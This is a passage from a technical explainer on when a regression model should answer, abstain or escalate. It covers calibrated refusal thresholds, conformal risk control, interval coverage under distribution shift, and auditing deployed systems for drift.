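The best choice between answering, refusing and escalating depends on the expected loss of each, which a system in use can only estimate. A refusal rule is safe in a checkable sense if it comes with a bound on the harm among the cases the model answers and the conditions under which that bound holds. For the depth network, the bound might be that at most 1% of the distances it reports are wrong by more than 2 metres, on photographs from the same cameras and city as the calibration data.

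Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, define this harm as

E[A · L] / E[A],

where A is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses, and L is the loss from the answer. It is the same selective risk that appears on a risk–coverage curve. Yu and Liu also put a lower bound on coverage, because a system that answers almost nothing can have a very low risk and still be useless.

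Their result requires a loss with an upper limit, and squared error has none. A single large enough miss, unlike any in the calibration data, could push the average above any bound. We can cap the loss, or we can count only failures, such as misses of more than 2 metres, though a bound on the number of failures does not limit their size.

### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

We can set a refusal threshold by calculating the uncertainty score for each of a set of labelled cases held out from training. For any threshold, the model would answer the cases that score below it, and we can count the failures among them. The best threshold lets the model answer the most cases while keeping the failure rate within the target.

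We set the threshold on the scores themselves, so only their order matters. The total variance is therefore an adequate score even if its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is wrong.

A poor ranking reduces coverage but does not make the bound false. Suppose the model fails on 50 of 1,000 held-out cases and the target failure rate is 1%. If all 50 failures are among the 200 most uncertain cases, the model can answer the other 800. If the uncertainty score is unrelated to the errors, about 5% of the answers will be failures at any threshold, and the rule should refuse everything. Wang's supervised counts ranked errors hardly better than chance, so a system that used them would refuse almost every case.

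To set an escalation threshold, we also need the reviewer's answers on the held-out cases, as in learning to defer.

### Three hundred answers without a failure

A low failure rate on the held-out cases could be luck. If the true failure rate among answered cases is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 answers without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n answers without a failure is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such answers.

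| Failures in 300 answers | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The 300 cases must all be ones the model answers, so at 60% coverage we would have to label about 500 cases to get them. They must also be independent, so we could not use 300 consecutive frames from one drive through a city.

The calculation also assumes that we fixed the threshold before looking at these cases. Suppose we try 20 scores, each with a true failure rate of 1% among the cases answered. Each has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures in 300 answers. If the tests are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one score passes, and we would then wrongly report that its failure rate is below 1%. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error probability among the 20 scores, which raises the number of failure-free answers required from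 about 300 to about 600.

Yu and Liu build this kind of correction into their method. They use one dataset to train the model and the score, a second to choose a finite list of candidate thresholds, and a third, used only once, to test them all. Their bounds hold for all the candidates simultaneously, so the user can pick the best one that passes. If none passes, the method reports that the target is infeasible.

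### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. The simplest version calculates the model's absolute error on each held-out labelled case and sorts the errors. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, we take the 90th smallest error and report every new prediction plus or minus that amount. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error.

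This argument requires no assumptions about the model, which can be inaccurate or overconfident. It does require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition.

The guaranteed 90% is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. With 99 calibration cases, the interval coverage a user actually gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. Because the guarantee also averages over inputs, intervals that never contain a pedestrian's true distance can still reach 90% coverage overall if pedestrians make up 5% of the cases.

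Letting the model refuse cases weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the intervals miss 10% of all outcomes and the model answers 70% of cases. If every miss falls among the answered cases, the intervals miss 14% of those. We can avoid this by fixing the refusal rule first and then calibrating the intervals only on cases the model answers. Rubi and Katz suggest calibrating on answered cases as an extension of their method.

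### Conformal risk control

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extend the method from missed intervals to other losses. A setting λ controls how cautious the system is, and the loss on each case must never rise as λ rises. If R̂(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss, they choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

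The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. The extra term B/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the new case has the worst possible loss.

For refusal, we can count a failure as 1 and a correct answer or a refusal as 0. The condition becomes (failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where n includes the refused cases. A target of 1% then requires 99 calibration cases without a failure, compared with about 300 failure-free answers in the earlier calculation. The requirement is lower because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a system that marks polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it missed more than 10% on many individual splits.

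Conformal risk control also uses a different denominator, since it bounds E[A · L], the failures per case received rather than per answer. If the model answers only a fifth of the cases, a bound of 1% per case received allows up to 5% of the answers to be failures.

We can't apply the method directly to the failure rate among answers, because that rate can rise as the system becomes more cautious. If one of ten answers is a failure and the system starts to refuse one of the correct ones, the rate goes from 10% to 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that can rise this way, the procedure's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these losses if the calibration procedure is stable, meaning that one extra case has little effect on the result.

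Yu and Liu get around the problem by rewriting the target. The selective risk is at most α exactly when

E[A · (L − α)] ≤ 0,

which is an ordinary average that we can bound from data. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, as in the calculation with 300 answers. They tested it on image classification and segmentation. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), an earlier method that combines refusal with prediction sets for classifiers, leaves regression to future work.

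All of these guarantees apply to new cases from the same source as the calibration data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) identifies the standard method's assumption of exchangeability as a limitation, since real applications may violate it.

### What happens to intervals under distribution shift

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured the effect of such violations on image regression. They calibrated 90% intervals from several methods on validation images, then tested them on images from a different source. When the task was to count cells in microscope images, every method's coverage was close to 90% with no shift. An ensemble's coverage fell to about 59% when the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. Conformal methods also failed on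 many of the datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that theoretical guarantees can create "a false sense of security" if users do not examine the assumptions.

Under one rule, the network refused to answer for images whose features had a low density among the training images. On the shifted cell images, it answered 54% of the cases, and interval coverage rose from about 54% to 89%. Refusing cases with a high predicted variance barely helped. The density rule was much less useful on real data. For estimates of heart volume, the network answered 71% of the cases, and interval coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

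*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the most thorough recent test for engineering data. It compares 12 methods on seven datasets at three levels of shift. With no shift, the training and test cases were a random split of the same data. Under mild shift, the test cases were concentrated at one end of a variable such as temperature, but still overlapped the training cases. Under severe shift, five of the datasets required extrapolation, for example from concrete up to 28 days old to older concrete. In the other two, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the outcome changed. One involved jet engines with a new type of fault, and the other an air-quality sensor in its first winter.

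The table shows interval coverage for seven of the methods, averaged over the datasets, with a target of 95%. The last column gives the average interval width as a fraction of the outcome's full range.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
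| Dropout sampling | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees, mean and variance | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |

None of the methods that always gave an answer came near 95% under severe shift. A statistical test found no consistent difference in the quality of their intervals, but the test had little power with seven datasets. The benchmark did not include an evidential network, so it can't show how one would rank. But any model would face the benchmark's central difficulty, which is that data from one range of temperatures can't show how large the errors will be in another.

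The methods failed for different reasons. Decision trees predict a constant outside the training range, so on a dataset of buildings, the tree-based methods predicted roughly the same heating load at 40% glazing as they had learned at 25%. The true load was higher, and their intervals contained only 2% to 4% of the outcomes. Gaussian processes did better because they produced wide intervals, but the width depended on the kernel. For a ship's turbine, the default kernel gave intervals twice as wide as the outcome's full range, which contained every outcome but were too wide to be useful.

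Under severe shift, the ensemble underestimated its errors, but this failure was more encouraging because its intervals still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. A ranking of this kind can support a refusal rule, but a threshold set on the old data would accept too many predictions with large errors.

Choosing settings by their performance on the old data didn't help either. Improvements on validation data predicted improvements with no shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under mild shift (0.40), but hardly at all under severe shift (0.04).

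### A method that refuses under shift

One of the 12 methods, weighted conformal prediction, gives no interval when no finite one can reach the required 95% coverage. The method weights each calibration case by how much more common its inputs are in the new data than in the old. No finite interval is enough if the new case's own weight is too large compared with the others.

Under severe shift, the method withheld predictions for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues consider this appropriate because the calibration data contain no information about errors in the new region. On the concrete dataset, the method made predictions for only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and even then only 67% of the outcomes fell inside the interval.

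Under mild shift, refusals came mainly from a shortage of relevant calibration cases. Even with equal weights, a 95% interval needs at least 19 cases, because with fewer the required rank falls beyond the largest error. Unequal weights make the calibration set effectively smaller. The method refused 54% of cases on the building data, where the effective size was 12, and at most 1% on four datasets where it was above 120. Better estimates of the weights would not have solved the problem, because the method refused slightly more often when Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with the exact weights, which they knew because they had constructed the shift.

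Weighting can't correct a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the weights depend only on the inputs. The method's results on the engine and air-quality data were good, though no theorem guaranteed them. It answered 63% of the engine cases, and its intervals contained 97% of those outcomes. For air quality, the figures were 32% and 95%.

The engine data also show how easily a calibration set can break exchangeability, because each engine contributes many rows. When Lawal and colleagues put rows from the same engines in both the training and calibration sets, the constant-width conformal intervals became about a quarter narrower, and their coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, even with no shift. The calibration errors were too small because the model had been trained on other rows from the same engines.

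### Field tests of evidential regression

Evidential regression has produced some favourable results in practical tests. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) used the multivariate version to guide a four-legged robot up staircases. The network takes a laser scan and predicts five points on the route ahead, more than ten times a second. The group trained it on 21 staircases and tested it on four others. They added artificial scans from shifted viewpoints, with corrected routes, to prepare it for positions the human demonstrators had never been in.

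The robot needed one manual intervention on the four staircases with the extra scans and eight without them. A version that treated the two coordinates of each point separately needed three with the scans and eleven without. The controller did not use the uncertainty estimates in this test, so the result shows that the predicted routes improved, but not that the estimates were good.

Dong and colleagues recalibrated the predicted regions on two of the test staircases and measured their coverage of the true points on the other two, with a target of 90%. With the original training and calibration data, the regions contained 49% to 73% of the true points, depending on how far ahead the point was. Adding the extra scans to both datasets raised coverage to 84% to 92%. Adding them only to the calibration data gave 73% to 91%, with regions 1.2 to 2.2 times as large. The improvement therefore came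 from more varied data and recalibration of the whole Student-t predictive, neither of which depends on the aleatoric–epistemic split. Dong and colleagues rejected ensembles as too slow and did not compare against one.

A chemistry application does use the split. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, correct each prediction with the measured values of similar training molecules. In the simplest version, a neighbour's measurement moves the prediction by a fraction

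epistemic variance / (epistemic variance + neighbour's noise)

of the gap between them. The neighbour's noise is at least the aleatoric variance and grows as the molecules become less alike. For an identical molecule, the fraction is the epistemic share, 1/(1 + ν), so a wrong split gives the neighbour the wrong weight.

The full method reduced the prediction error on 14 of 16 datasets, by a median of 19.4%. This is a substantial benefit from an evidential network, but it does not confirm the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A version that chose neighbours by structural similarity alone reduced the error by a median of 5.1% on the datasets where similar molecules have similar properties. Most of the gain came from learning which neighbours were relevant, and Gruich and colleagues identify the choice of neighbours as the bottleneck. Before any correction, the evidential networks'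 90% intervals contained 41% to 81% of the outcomes on those datasets, similar to the 34% to 84% for ensembles of five networks.

Ensembles are not a safe fallback. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls them a strong practical baseline, but they were badly overconfident in other recent tests. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an ensemble of ten networks predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. Its average error was 2.9%, but its 95% bands contained 42.2% of the true values overall and 5% in the worst of the five test simulations.

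*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion. At a horizon of 100 steps, intervals that should have contained 68% of the outcomes contained only 15%, even though the ensemble's networks were trained independently. Multiplying the uncertainty by a separate factor for each horizon corrected the scale for the released model. For a model that had never seen the test episodes, the same kind of correction met the paper's standard in only 17 of 36 cases.

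### Finding confident errors

A single figure for accuracy or interval coverage can hide several kinds of failure, which different checks reveal. One is a confident error far from the training data, such as the manuscript-dating network's errors on unfamiliar scripts. A good way to detect these errors is to compare the uncertainty score with a plain measure of distance from the training examples. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, treat distance in a network's feature space as a method of estimating uncertainty in its own right.

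You can run this check by holding back the cases at one end of a variable that will change in use, such as temperature or curing age, and comparing the failures that remain when each score is used to reject the same number of cases. If rejecting by distance leaves fewer failures, the network is giving confident predictions where it has no data. In the wine test, distance alone separated red from white wines almost perfectly. Measuring distance in the original inputs as well as in the network's features is useful because feature collapse can map an unfamiliar input close to familiar ones.

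Measuring an input's distance from the training data does not reveal confident errors on inputs close to that data. For example, a network may estimate how far away a pedestrian in an ordinary street is as if the pedestrian were a post. Training the same network from several random seeds can reveal such errors. If five networks give distances ranging from 8 to 15 metres for the same pixel, each with an error bar of half a metre, most of them must be overconfident. Developers can make this comparison before deployment, so the deployed system still needs only one run of one network.

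Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same mistake from the same labels. Checking subgroups separately can help find these shared mistakes. In the engineering benchmark, most methods' interval coverage under mild shift was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the worst subgroup than on average. A failure rate for pedestrians alone can reveal an error that is hidden in the average over all pixels, but bounding that rate near 1% requires 300 answers about pedestrians with no failures.

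### Finding wasted reviews

A system can also fail by sending reviewers many noisy cases that they can't improve. One test is to select the same number of cases for escalation using the epistemic estimate and then using the total variance, and compare the two lists. If the lists are nearly identical, the epistemic estimate adds little to the decision. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the lists should match when the noise is the same everywhere.

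The deciding figure is the share of the model's squared error that reviewers remove. In the cost model, an ideal expert removes 80% of the expected squared error on input B, which resembles the pedestrian, but only 5% on input A, which resembles the shop window. If reviewers remove little of the error on cases chosen by the epistemic estimate, and no more than on cases chosen by total variance, the estimate probably reflects noise. Inaccurate reviewers could produce the same result, so it helps to also measure their errors on a random sample of cases.

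### Finding drift after calibration

A threshold that was right at launch can stop working when conditions change. In the air-quality data, Lawal and colleagues trained models on measurements up to the end of November and tested them through the winter. Interval coverage was 93% to 97% on held-out hours from the earlier period, but from December to March it fell to 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process and 77% to 84% for an ensemble. Almost all the winter inputs were within the earlier range on every measurement, so checking each input's range would have given little warning.

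The operator can detect this kind of change reliably only from new outcomes. Refused and escalated cases often get a label anyway, but the bound does not cover them, so the operator has to audit a random sample of the answered cases, including those where the model was most confident. User complaints cannot replace this audit, because users notice some errors more easily than others.

Suppose the operator checks ten answers a day and raises an alarm if three or more of a week's 70 checks fail. If the failure rate stays at 1%, the alarm sounds in about 3% of weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, it sounds in about 69% of weeks, so the operator will probably notice within two weeks. If the rate rises to 2%, it sounds in only 17% of weeks, and the rise could easily go unnoticed for a month.

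An operator who recalculates the 95% limit after every audit may get a good result by chance, just as someone who tries 20 scores may. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) addresses this with an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often the operator checks it. It calculates the bound from a recent window of cases, dividing the average loss from answers by the share of cases answered. A short window responds quickly to a change but contains few labels, so its bound is loose. At ten audits a day, it takes 30 days to collect the 300 answers that would bound the failure rate near 1% in a single check, and a bound that allows repeated checks needs more answers.
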